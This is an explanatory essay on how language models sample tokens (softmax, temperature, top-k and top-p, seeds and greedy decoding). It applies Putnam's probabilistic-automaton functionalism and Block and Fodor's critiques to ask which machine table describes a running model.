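# Token sampling and the functional organization of language models

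## How does a language model pick its next token?

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large models of this type. To produce text, a second procedure has to choose one continuation, add it to the text, and run the model again on the longer text. Engineers call this choice sampling when it involves chance.

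The unit of text is the token, which is a word or part of a word. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The vocabulary stays the same while the model runs, so the model chooses from the same set of tokens at every step. The context is the sequence of tokens already in place when a step begins. In a chatbot, it includes the user's question, any hidden instructions from the company running the service, the earlier conversation, and the part of the answer the model has already produced.

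### One step, from context to token

The network consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed, and the arithmetic that combines them with the context. That arithmetic condenses the context into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The network also holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary. To score each token, it multiplies that token's vector by the context vector entry by entry and adds up the products, sometimes along with a small constant. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through the calculation with two-entry vectors. The raw scores are called logits, and they can be negative. No step so far is random, so the same weights, context and details of the arithmetic give the same logits.

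Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the next stage with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The four words get probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

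The network finishes without choosing a next token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, advises against the common phrase that a model predicts the next best word. The output is the whole set of probabilities, and selecting one word from it is a separate decision problem. The sampler is the procedure that turns the network's scores into one chosen token.

Samplers usually reshape the probabilities before choosing. The commonest way is to divide every logit by a positive number $T$, the temperature, and only then apply softmax:

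$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits, which shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, while a higher one narrows the gaps and makes the probabilities more even. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At temperature 10, the four words all have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. The name comes from thermodynamics, where a hot system moves among many states and a cold one mostly stays in the few with low energy.

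An equivalent method is easier to use by hand. Since $e^{z/T}$ is $e^z$ raised to the power $1/T$, one can raise each of the original probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This method also makes it easy to see that temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens and that, at any positive temperature, every token keeps some chance of selection.

That second limit causes trouble over a long text. Most of the vocabulary is implausible at any given point, and although each implausible token is very unlikely, there are tens of thousands of them. Aboulalaâ supposes that together they hold 3 percent of the probability. Over 500 tokens, a sampler that draws from the full list is then practically certain to pick at least one, and the network computes every later token from a context that includes it. Many samplers therefore cut off the unlikely tokens.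 Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales those that remain. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order from the most likely until their total probability reaches a threshold $p$, often between 0.9 and 0.95. After "The capital of France is", where one continuation dominates, top-p may keep only one or two tokens, whereas top-k with $k$ at 50 would keep 49 poor alternatives. Samplers conventionally apply temperature first, then top-k, then top-p, and the order can affect which tokens remain.

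The network does not determine any of these numbers. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes temperature as chosen by ad hoc experiment for each application. The user does not always make the choice. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model accepts requests that specify temperature, top-p or top-k but ignores the values.

The sampler then draws a token at random. In effect, it divides a line from 0 to 1 into pieces, one for each remaining token and each as long as that token's probability. It obtains a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose piece contains it. In the four-word example at temperature 1, "all" occupies the line from 0 to 0.44 and "the" from 0.44 to 0.77, so the number 0.50 selects "the". Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at the line. The random number carries no information about language, so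 everything the system has learned about language affects the draw only through the lengths of the pieces.

Software often samples tokens in another way, called the Gumbel-max trick. It divides each logit by the temperature, adds a separate random number to each result, and picks the token with the largest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell, the method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The two methods therefore have the same statistics, though they can pick different tokens on a given occasion even with the same random number generator.

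The chosen token goes onto the end of the context, and the step repeats until the sampler selects a special token that marks the end of the text, or until the text reaches a length limit. Because each token becomes part of the context for all later ones, one different draw can change the rest of the output. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service program that acts on what the model writes. Depending on the draw, the model may write text that the program treats as an instruction to look up the order or to pass the case to a human.

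### Greedy decoding, and where the random numbers come from

A sampler can also skip the draw and always take the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin observe that, given the same model and context, greedy decoding produces exactly the same string every time (apart from small numerical differences that can arise when a company serves many users at once). They also report that the text tends to be generic and repetitive, and that for most tasks people prefer sampled decoding, which uses the draw.

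Greedy decoding is also called "temperature zero", although the formula is undefined there because it would require dividing by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software usually treats this setting as a special case and switches to greedy or nearly greedy decoding. The name is still reasonable because the probability of the top token approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) accordingly treats greedy decoding as the extreme case in which one token has all the probability. Greedy decoding differs from the formula's limit only when there is an exact tie. If two tokens share the highest logit, the limit gives each a probability of one half, whereas a greedy program picks one by a fixed rule, typically whichever comes first in the vocabulary.

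The random numbers in sampled decoding normally come from a pseudo-random generator rather than a physical source of randomness. The generator is an algorithm that computes a long stream of numbers that look statistically random. Each time it returns a number, it updates its internal state by a fixed rule. The seed is a number that sets the initial state and therefore determines the entire stream.

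A sampled run is therefore repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal show this for two copies of a model that start with the same context and with their random number generators in the same state. The copies compute the same probabilities and receive the same random number, so they select the same token. Their contexts and generator states still match after that, so they select the same next token too. Hydari and Iqbal also supply a script to test this on two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, at temperature 0.8 with top-k set to 50. Given the same seed and matching software on an ordinary processor, the copies should write the same 40 tokens. Both must also use their random numbers in the same order, because one extra request by either copy would give them different numbers from then on.

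Hydari and Iqbal describe the sampler's output as a draw from a probability distribution when the state of the random number generator is left unspecified. When that state is specified and everything else is held fixed, they describe the output as a deterministic function of the sampler's inputs.

### A model with two tokens

Real vocabularies are far too large for calculation by hand, but a toy model with only two tokens, a and b, has all the same parts. Its probabilities depend on nothing except the last token in the context. After a, it gives a probability 0.6 and b probability 0.4. After b, it gives a 0.7 and b 0.3. (Logits that yield these numbers are 0.405 for a and 0 for b in the first case, and 0.847 and 0 in the second.)

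To find the effect of temperature 0.5, raise each probability to the power $1/0.5$, that is, square it. After a, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and 0.36 divided by their sum is about 0.69. At temperature 2 one takes square roots instead. The results are these:

| Temperature | Probability of a after a | Probability of a after b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
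| 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Suppose the context is the single token a, the generator's next four numbers are 0.35, 0.72, 0.65 and 0.91, and a has the lower part of the line. At temperature 1, 0.35 falls below the cut at 0.6 and selects a. The last token is still a, so the cut stays at 0.6, and 0.72 selects b. The last token is now b, so the cut moves to 0.7, and 0.65 selects a, although it would have selected b one step earlier. The last number, 0.91, selects b. The new text is a b a b.

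With the same four numbers at temperature 2, the third draw picks b instead of a, because the cut after b is now at 0.60, and the text is a b b b. At temperature 0.5, all four draws fall on the same sides of the cuts as at temperature 1, so the text is again a b a b. Greedy decoding doesn't use the numbers and gives a a a a. This is the most likely four-token text at temperature 1, with probability $0.6^4$, or about 0.13, but sampling at that temperature produces a different text 87 percent of the time.

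Cutting off unlikely tokens can make the next token certain in one context and leave it random in another. With top-p at 0.65 and temperature 1, *a* always follows *b* because *a* alone reaches the threshold there. After *a*, the probability of *a* is only 0.6, so both tokens remain and the sampler still chooses between them at random. If the sampler first applies a temperature of 0.5, *a* reaches the threshold in both contexts and the result is the same as greedy decoding. The network's weights are the same in all these cases.

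A running language model has a network, a temperature, perhaps a cut-off for unlikely tokens, a method of drawing the token, and a seed. Which of these count as part of the model is of little practical concern to an engineer, but it matters to functionalism, a theory of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in the system it belongs to, not what that system is made of. The role consists of the state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. In Hilary Putnam's 1967 version, which was based on a machine governed by probabilities, to have a mind is to have a certain organization of states, inputs and outputs. The question for a functionalist is which of the language model's parts, if any, belong to the organization they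 would identify with a mind.

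## What did Putnam mean by a probabilistic automaton?

In *The nature of mental states* (1975, a reprint of his 1967 paper "Psychological Predicates"), Putnam asks whether pain is a state of the brain. He treats this as an empirical question, like whether temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules. People could tell that a stove was hot before anyone knew about molecules, yet temperature turned out to be molecular energy. Similarly, pain could be a brain state even though people know they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains. Putnam hypothesizes that pain is instead a functional state of the whole organism, and he explains functional states using the theory of computing machines.

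### From the Turing machine to the probabilistic automaton

A Turing machine is an abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite number of internal states, and it reads and prints symbols on a tape. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed rule gives the machine's next action and its next state. The full list of these rules is called the machine table.

The philosopher Ned Block gives a small example, a vending machine that sells Coke for ten cents. The machine in Block (1978), *Troubles with Functionalism*, has no tape. Coins are its inputs, and Cokes and change are its outputs:

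| Input | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, goes to state 2 | Gives a Coke, goes to state 1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke, stays in state 1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to state 1 |

The table doesn't specify what the two states consist of. State 1 is whatever condition of the machine makes it respond to coins as the first column describes, and either gears or a circuit could do that. Block suggests thinking of state 1 as wanting a dime and state 2 as wanting a nickel. No functionalist believes that a vending machine wants anything, but the simplest machine version of functionalism defines people's mental states in the same way, with a vastly larger table.

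Putnam replaces the tape of Turing's machine with sensory inputs and motor outputs, and he lets the rules involve chance. The table of a probabilistic automaton gives the probabilities of the possible next states and of the possible motor outputs for every combination of a state and a complete set of sensory inputs. Suppose the vending machine has a worn spring. When it is in state 2 and receives a nickel, it gives a Coke and returns to state 1 with probability 0.99. With probability 0.01, it keeps the nickel, gives nothing and stays in state 2. Describing this machine with just these states and inputs requires a table of probabilities rather than fixed rules.

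A Turing machine is a probabilistic automaton whose transition probabilities are all 0 or 1, and so is the vending machine with a good spring. A system therefore needs no randomness to be a probabilistic automaton, and greedy decoding does not by itself exclude a language model from the definition.

If $S_i$ is the current state and $I$ the input, the table contains $P(S_j \mid S_i, I)$ for every possible next state $S_j$ and $P(O_k \mid S_i, I)$ for every possible output $O_k$. Putnam mentions the two sets of probabilities one after the other, and Block's version of the table lists them separately. For the worn machine, separate lists show that a Coke comes out 99 percent of the time and that the machine returns to state 1 equally often, but not that both happen on the same occasions. A machine that sometimes gave the Coke without clearing the customer's credit could have the same two lists.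 Giving a probability to each pair of next state and output, $P(S_j, O_k \mid S_i, I)$, removes the ambiguity. Describing a language model requires the pairs, because the token it emits becomes part of the context for its next step.

Putnam had been moving toward probabilities for several years. Piccinini (2004), in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, traces his thinking through the 1960s. In 1960 Putnam drew an analogy between minds and Turing machines, but denied that human mental states form a closed causal system the way a machine's states do. By 1961 he thought that "a Turing machine plus random elements" was a reasonable model of the brain. Turing had also considered computers with a random element. In another 1967 paper, "The Mental Life of Some Machines", Putnam called it somewhat unlikely that the mind or the brain is a Turing machine. He argued a priori that the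 connections among brain states and mental states are more likely to be probabilistic than deterministic, and that time delays probably matter.

In the same paper, Putnam claimed that a Turing machine can simulate a probabilistic automaton as closely as one likes, so no observation could show which of the two a brain is. Piccinini objects that Putnam gave neither an argument nor a reference for this claim. But sampling software is an everyday case similar to what Putnam had in mind, since its pseudo-random generator imitates chance by fixed rules.

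### What a Description is

One physical system can realize many automata at once, so Putnam introduces the term "Description". A Description of a system S is any true statement that S has distinct states $S_1, S_2, \dots, S_n$ that are related to one another and to the sensory inputs and motor outputs by the transition probabilities in a given machine table. He calls this table the functional organization of S relative to that Description. The state S is in at a given time is its total state relative to that Description. Someone who knows that the vending machine is in state 2 knows that a nickel will now get a Coke, but may know nothing about the mechanism.

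A Description has to be true of what the system actually did and of what it would have done in a different state or with a different input. Block makes this point about the table in a revised text of *Troubles with Functionalism*.

On this definition, a state is nothing more than its place in the table. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, illustrates this with a two-state machine that reports whether it has seen an odd or an even number of 1s. Block argues that one can explain what the first state is only by giving its relations to the second state, to the input and to the words "Odd" and "Even". Two devices made of different materials can therefore be in the same state. Changing the probabilities also changes the table. When the temperature in the two-token model rises from 1 to 2, the probability of *a* after *a* falls from 0.60 to 0.55. If those numbers are transition probabilities,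 the two settings have different tables, even if the texts look similar. Whether they are transition probabilities depends on which Description one gives.

That choice is open because a system has a functional organization only relative to a Description. In *What Psychological States are Not* (1972), the philosophers Ned Block and Jerry Fodor report an extreme case that Putnam mentioned to them, the "null" machine, which has one state and never leaves it. If nothing counts as a change of state, every object realizes the null machine, including people and stones, though both also have more informative Descriptions.

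Comparisons between systems are relative in the same way. Block considers two tests of whether two systems are functionally equivalent, given a fixed choice of inputs and outputs. The looser test requires that at least one machine table describe both systems. The stricter test requires that every table that describes either system also describe the other. The looser test is too easy to pass if any table will do, so Block requires a "reasonably adequate" one. He admits that this is vague and that he sees no way to avoid the vagueness. Anyone who asks whether two ways of running a network make one functional system or two has to choose between such tests first.

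The table also presupposes a boundary around the system. It defines the states and inputs, but Putnam assumes that the physical sense organs and motor organs are known in advance. Block describes this step as drawing a line between the inside and the outside. The line falls inside the body if only nerve impulses count as inputs and outputs, and at the skin if the inputs are stimulation of the sense organs and the outputs are bodily movements.

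Block's best-known thought experiment shows why it matters what counts as an input to a system. He imagines the people of China, linked by two-way radio to one another and to an artificial body, together carrying out the machine table of a single human being. A critic might object that a flood of the Yangtze could disrupt this system by disturbing its members, but would have no such effect on the human. Block replies that whoever specifies the system also gets to specify its inputs. He counts only the neural signals in the artificial body, so the flood is a malfunction, like a bomb in a computer. The same people and body have other Descriptions on which signals in the citizens' own nerves are inputs, but under those Descriptions the system is not equivalent to the human. The random number that reaches a sampler raises a similar problem, since it can be treated either as an input or as part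 of the system.

Block thinks that allowing inputs and outputs of any type, with no separate account of the organs, would attribute minds to far too many systems. A rich sheik who controlled Bolivia's economy could arrange its credits and debits to match his own machine table, and the economy would then count as having a mind. Requiring nerve impulses would instead exclude every machine without neurons. Block doubts that any physical account of inputs and outputs avoids both errors.

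### The hypothesis about pain

With these terms in place, Putnam states his hypothesis in four clauses:

1. All organisms that can feel pain are probabilistic automata.
2. Every organism that can feel pain has at least one Description of a certain kind. To be capable of feeling pain is to have an appropriate kind of functional organization.
3. No organism that can feel pain can be divided into parts that separately have Descriptions of that kind.
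4. Each Description of that kind has a special subset of sensory inputs. An organism that fits the Description feels pain whenever it receives an input from this subset, and at no other time.

Putnam concedes that this is vague, though he thinks it no vaguer than the claim that pain is a brain state. The "certain kind" of organization in the second clause must include something like a ranking of preferences and something like an ability to learn from experience. It would be natural to add pain sensors, which normally signal damage to the body or dangerous temperatures and pressures. The inputs in the special subset must also rank very low in the organism's preferences.

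Under the second clause, creatures in pain must all have a certain kind of table, but they need not have the same table. The fourth clause ties pain to certain inputs within such an organization. Many later accounts of Putnam's theory simplify this by identifying each type of mental state with one state in the machine table.

Putnam added the third clause to keep a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain, but the clause has proved hard to word. Block observes that if it excludes only wholes whose parts all have the relevant organization, it fails to exclude his own artificial creatures, because their mechanical bodies and sense organs do not have it. If it excludes any whole with even one part that has the organization, it excludes pregnant women and people with sentient parasites.

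Block also considers a version that excludes a system only if the offending parts play a crucial role in giving the whole its organization. As a counterexample, he imagines tiny people who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons, and who imitate ordinary matter so well that a visitor can eat and breathe the imitation. After a few years, the visitor's body consists mostly of these ships. Block thinks the visitor could still feel pain, because the electrochemistry of the synapses would be the same as before. So it seems that a whole can have a mind even if it depends on parts that have minds of their own.

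Putnam calls the first clause redundant and in fact empty, "since everything is a Probabilistic Automaton under some Description." Piccinini thinks this claim is mistaken, or at best trivial. He argues that everything is clearly a Turing machine only in the sense that a Turing machine can simulate anything's behavior to some degree, and for most complex physical systems the simulation soon diverges from the real behavior. Besides, a system that a computer can simulate need not be organized like a computer. Piccinini thinks that a system computes only if its function is to turn strings of symbols into other strings by a general rule of the right type. On this view, hurricanes do not compute because they have no function, stomachs because they do not work on strings, and genuine random number generators because they produce strings without following such a rule.

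Piccinini's criticism counts against the idea that everything computes, and he reads Putnam's "probabilistic automaton" as another name for a probabilistic Turing machine. Putnam's claim that everything is a probabilistic automaton can still hold in a weaker sense, because the null machine supplies a true Description of everything. In that sense, a language model is trivially a probabilistic automaton. A functionalist needs to know whether any of the model's Descriptions is of the kind in Putnam's second clause, and changing the sampler could affect the answer.

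### How similar must two tables be?

Putnam's argument against the brain-state theory depends on comparing species. An octopus and a mammal can both be hungry, although the physical states of their nervous systems are probably very different. People identify hunger, thirst and aggression by behavior, so any animal that counts as thirsty must at least seem to seek drink and to stop when it has had enough. Putnam expects such states to have "more or less similar" transition probabilities in different species, within limits he calls wide and ill defined, but he does not say how to measure the similarity. He writes that the difficult step will be to get from models of particular organisms to a standard form for the psychological description of all of them.

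Block and Fodor criticize a theory without any such allowance, which they draw from Putnam's work but which is stricter than his four clauses. It says that each organism with a psychology has a unique best Description, and that each of the organism's psychological states is identical to one of the states in that Description. Two states of a probabilistic automaton are the same only if they have the same possible outputs and next states, with the same probabilities. Suppose two people differ only in that, when they stub a toe, one is most likely to say "damn" and the other "darn". The states that lead to these words have different output probabilities, so on the strict theory the two people do not have the same type of pain.

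The difference then spreads to other states. A second vending machine might be exactly like Block's except that it never gives change. In state 2 it responds to a dime with a Coke and keeps the extra nickel, so its state 2 differs from the original's. Its state 1 also differs, even though either coin brings the same immediate result from both machines in that state. A state's identity depends on which states follow it, and a nickel takes each machine from state 1 to its own version of state 2. The two machines therefore have no state in common.

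Block and Fodor argue that if a deterministic automaton can get from every state to every other by some series of steps, then two such automata that do not share all their states share none. They say that the argument extends to probabilistic automata in an obvious way. Changing one entry in a probabilistic table from 0.99 to 0.98 is then enough to make all the states different. Block later applied this to people. The person who says "damn" and the person who says "darn" would differ in their pains, in their desires to avoid pain, in the beliefs that interact with those desires, and so on until they had almost no mental states in common.

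This is a serious problem for anyone who identifies mental states with single entries in a complete table. It less clearly refutes Putnam's own hypothesis, because two different tables can both be of the kind his second clause requires. Block and Fodor suggest that Putnam had this sort of difficulty in mind when he wrote about the step to a standard form. But his hypothesis avoids the objection only because the "certain kind" of Description is left undefined, and anyone who defines it will have to decide which differences between tables to ignore.

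The most direct reply is to accept an approximate match, as Putnam's "more or less similar" suggests, and count two states as the same if their probabilities are close enough. The difficulty is that a fixed margin can match one state to two others that don't match each other. Suppose that two tables in the two-token model match when no probability differs by more than 0.15. At temperatures 0.5, 1 and 2, the probability of *a* after *b* is 0.84, 0.70 and 0.60, and the probabilities after *a* are closer together than that. The table for temperature 1 then matches both of the others, but the tables for 0.5 and 2 do not match, because 0.84 and 0.60 differ by 0.24. An approximate match therefore can't be identity, since if the first state is the same as the second and the second is the same as the third, the first must be the same as the third. An approximate match can show that two systems are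 similar to a certain degree, but counting types of state requires some further principle.

A margin also applies equally to all probabilities, although some small differences matter more to psychology than others. Block concludes that functionalists need to define mental states using only part of the theory. That may be possible for pain, if all pains share some functional feature. He is less hopeful about beliefs and meanings, because functionalists might have to separate the connections that make a belief the belief it is from those that merely accompany it, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a distinction exists.

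David Lewis, another founder of functionalism, defined a mental state by its typical causal role rather than by a machine table. He took that role from what everyone knows about the mind. Block (2007), in a longer survey also titled *What Is Functionalism?*, explains the method with a deliberately silly theory in which pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes wrinkled brows. Replacing the words "pain" and "worry" with variables defines pain as the state that pin pricks cause and that causes loud noises and some other state, which wrinkles the brow. The definition names no mental state. It also doesn't specify which loud noise the person makes, so "damn" and "darn" fit it equally well.

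Lewis also allowed for imperfect matches, because some common beliefs about the mind may be false. He required a state to satisfy only most of them, or in his words "a disjunction of conjunctions of most of them." This also helps with the problem of small differences, since a state can depart from the usual role of pain in a few respects and still be pain. Block objects that the definitions may become too coarse. Wine drinkers recognize the taste of tannin at once, but few people know anything about its typical causes and effects. Two such tastes could differ even if nothing in common knowledge distinguished them, and they would then be the same state under Lewis's definition. Requiring only most of the role makes such confusions more likely.

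Block and Fodor point out that their argument rules out only identifying mental states with single table states, and that mental states might still correspond to more abstract properties of the machine. They distinguish table states from computational states, which can be defined by any combination of inputs, outputs and table states, such as "has just gone through 372 table states". Computational states also avoid two of their other objections to table states. The first is that a person can think and feel at the same time, while an automaton is in only one table state at a time. The second is that a person could in principle have infinitely many different beliefs, such as that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4 and so on, while a machine table is a finite list. But Block and Fodor add that "some property or other" of a machine is a much weaker basis for a theory than a state in its table, since nobody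 knows in advance which properties will matter.

### Why Putnam gave the theory up

Putnam later became one of functionalism's main critics, above all in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Part of his case came from his work on meaning in the 1970s, in which he imagined a planet like Earth where the lakes and rivers contain a different liquid that looks and behaves like water. Block points out that a person's exact counterpart on that planet would have the same functional organization but would not believe that water is wet, because the counterpart has never had contact with water. A person's beliefs therefore depend partly on their surroundings, which a machine table that stops at the sense organs leaves out.

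Putnam also turned his argument about the octopus against his own theory. If creatures with different brains can share a mental state, then creatures with different programs can presumably share a belief, so the belief cannot be identical to a state of any one program. Finally, he argued that every ordinary physical object realizes every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs, in which case saying that an object realizes one would be uninformative. The first two arguments concern what beliefs are and leave his definitions of a Description and a functional organization usable. The last is also a problem for the definitions, unless stricter conditions determine when a physical system realizes a table.

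## Which automaton is a running language model?

Applying Putnam's definitions to a language model requires specifying its states, inputs and outputs and the probabilities that connect them. These depend on how much of the running program counts as the system. The network description includes only the network, which receives each chosen token as input. The probabilistic description adds the sampler, so the system emits tokens with certain probabilities. The seeded description also adds the state of the random number generator, which makes the system deterministic.

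The two-token model is small enough to write out all three tables, here at temperature 1 with no cut-off. Its output depends only on the last token, so two states are enough to describe its context, A when the last token is *a* and B when it is *b*.

### The network description

At each step, the network computes a list of probabilities from its context. A token then arrives and joins the context.

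| State | Output | Next state if *a* arrives | Next state if *b* arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *a* 0.60, *b* 0.40 | A | B |
| B | *a* 0.70, *b* 0.30 | A | B |

The numbers 0.60 and 0.40 are the network's output here, like the digits on a calculator's display. They are not transition probabilities, which are all 0 or 1 because the same context always gives the same list and an arriving token can change the context in only one way. A given token has the same effect whether it comes from the user or the sampler. Like any machine table, this one doesn't specify how likely each input is to arrive.

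Even the network alone has more than one table. Suppose a step begins when a token arrives and ends with the new list. Then *a* leads to the list 0.60 and 0.40 from either state, the rows for A and B are the same, and a single state is enough. (A real network would still need many states, because its output also depends on earlier tokens.)

The context can also be placed outside the system. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proposes this for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks. The model becomes a pure function that works on an external memory. With this boundary, the network has only one state and takes the whole context as input at every step.

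### The probabilistic description

With the sampler inside the system, the output is a token. The inputs are tokens from the user. While the model is writing, no token comes from outside, and the table has to treat this as an input too. For that input, the entries are:

| State | Emits *a* and goes to A | Emits *b* and goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 |

When the user supplies a token, the system emits nothing and moves to the matching state with probability 1. The numbers that were the network's output are now transition probabilities.

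*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives a similar description of models that reason in writing. The prompt sets the initial state, the trained network supplies the transition probabilities, and each written chain of reasoning is one sampled path. The states are the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it keeps in memory after processing the text so far. The context determines the activations, so using them as states gives the same probabilities as using contexts.

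Each entry in the table gives the probability of an output and a next state together. Separate lists for outputs and next states, which Putnam's wording suggests, would also describe a faulty machine that draws one token to emit and independently draws another to add to its context. In state A, this machine emits *a* but goes to B with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and emits *b* but goes to A with the same probability, so the token it adds to its context differs from the one it emits 48 percent of the time.

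The fault also changes the statistics of the text. From state A, the real model writes *a a* with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. In the faulty machine, the next state is independent of the first token, so the second token is *a* with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.64. The faulty machine therefore writes *a a* with probability 0.6 × 0.64, or about 0.38.

Cakir, Saleemi and Zimmermann (2021), in *On the Theory of Stochastic Automata*, avoid this problem by defining an automaton by the joint probability of its output and next state. In their account, automata whose outputs and next states are independent are a restricted type, while automata whose next state determines the output are fully general. A language model has the latter form because the last token of its new context is the one it just emitted.

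In a language model, the output also fixes the next state, given the current one. Baltieri and Virgo (2026), in *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation*, use the term unifilarity for this property. The joint probability then reduces to

$$P(S_j, O_k \mid S_i) = \begin{cases} P(O_k \mid S_i) & \text{if adding } O_k \text{ to } S_i \text{ gives } S_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

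So Putnam's separate lists need only one more rule, that the emitted token joins the context. Anyone who knows the starting context and sees each emitted token then always knows the model's state. An observer of the faulty machine could only estimate its state and revise the estimate after each token.

### The seeded description

A seeded table needs a generator with a limited number of states. Suppose a tiny one returns 0.35, 0.72, 0.65 and 0.91 in that order and then starts again. It has four states, one for each number it can return next. The system's state is now a pair, made up of the last token and the generator's state, so there are eight in all:

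| Last token | Next number 0.35 | Next number 0.72 | Next number 0.65 | Next number 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Emits *a* | Emits *b* | Emits *b* | Emits *b* |
| *b* | Emits *a* | Emits *b* | Emits *a* | Emits *b* |

In every case, the emitted token becomes the new last token and the generator moves on to its next number. If the last token is *a* and the next number is 0.35, the system writes *a b a b* and then repeats that pattern forever. Three of the eight pairs, including *b* with 0.72, never occur in this run. The table covers them because a user could type a token partway through.

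The probability 0.60 no longer appears in the table, since it only helped determine which numbers select which token. Four numbers are too few to give the right frequencies, because only one of them selects *a* after *a*. A good generator spreads its numbers evenly between 0 and 1, so about 60 percent of its states select *a* after *a*. Each entry in the probabilistic table is then the share of generator states that lead to that token.

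### Three true Descriptions of one run

All three tables fit the run in which the model starts from *a* and writes *a b a b*:

| Step | Network: output, then input | Probabilistic: output and its probability | Seeded: random number and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 and 0.40, then *a* | *a*, 0.60 | 0.35, *a* |
| 2 | 0.60 and 0.40, then *b* | *b*, 0.40 | 0.72, *b* |
| 3 | 0.70 and 0.30, then *a* | *a*, 0.70 | 0.65, *a* |
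| 4 | 0.60 and 0.40, then *b* | *b*, 0.40 | 0.91, *b* |

The probabilistic description assigns this text a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.07. The seeded description assigns it a probability of 1. The network description assigns it no probability, because in that description the text consists of inputs. These answers are compatible because they concern either different systems or different amounts of information about the same system.

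If the probabilistic description were false of ordinary software because the generator's state has already settled the next token, many familiar uses of probability would be false too. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, points out that a coin toss is also a causal process. Before the toss, the coin is already in a condition that will lead to heads or one that will lead to tails. People treat the result as random because they toss coins in a way that keeps them from telling these conditions apart. Hydari and Iqbal compare a sampled run to a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers to estimate a quantity. Statisticians can describe such a simulation probabilistically even though a fixed seed makes it repeatable.

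A philosopher who accepts only physical chance as real probability could still maintain the objection, because on that view the probabilistic description is true only when the random numbers come from a physical source. Putnam's definitions don't specify which kind of probability a machine table contains. If they allow other kinds, all three descriptions are true of the same program at the same time.

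Putnam's definitions also do not rank the three tables, since each is a functional organization relative to its own Description. His assumption that the motor organs are known in advance could narrow the choice, though he offers no method for finding the organs of a computer program. If the motor organ is whatever emits tokens, the network description no longer applies, because its output is a list of probabilities. The probabilistic and seeded descriptions would both remain, since they have the same inputs and outputs and differ only in their states.

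The boundary can also be drawn further out. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) defines a machine for the harness, the software that assembles an agent's prompts and runs its tools. A function maps the harness's current state and the text the language model returned to the harness's next state. The whole language model, including the sampler, is outside this machine and supplies its input.

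### How large is the table?

A real network's output can depend on every token in its context, so each possible context needs a state of its own. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, work out how many there are. Let $V$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $K$ the context window, which is the largest number of tokens the network can process at once. The number of contexts is

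$$V + V^2 + \dots + V^K.$$

When the window is full, their model deletes the oldest token before adding a new one, so the number of states stays finite however long the text becomes. (A program that stops at the length limit needs a final state instead.) If the only tokens are A and B, the formula gives two states for a window of one, A and B, and 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states for a window of three.

Zekri and colleagues wrote out the full table for a trained network of this size. They generated a sequence of 40 zeros and ones in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even, and trained a small GPT-style network on it. They then gave the network every possible context of one to three digits and recorded the resulting probabilities in a 14-by-14 table. Only 28 of the 196 entries can be above zero, because each context can lead only to the two contexts that result from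 adding a zero or a one.

The same calculation applies to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048. Almost all of its possible contexts fill the window, so the number of states is close to $50{,}257^{2048}$, or roughly $10^{9628}$, since $2{,}048 \times \log_{10} 50{,}257 \approx 9{,}628$. Zekri and colleagues put the number of nonzero transitions at about $10^{9632}$ and the training text at only $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens. Simmons mentions windows of at least a million tokens for recent models. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a million-token window gives about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ states.

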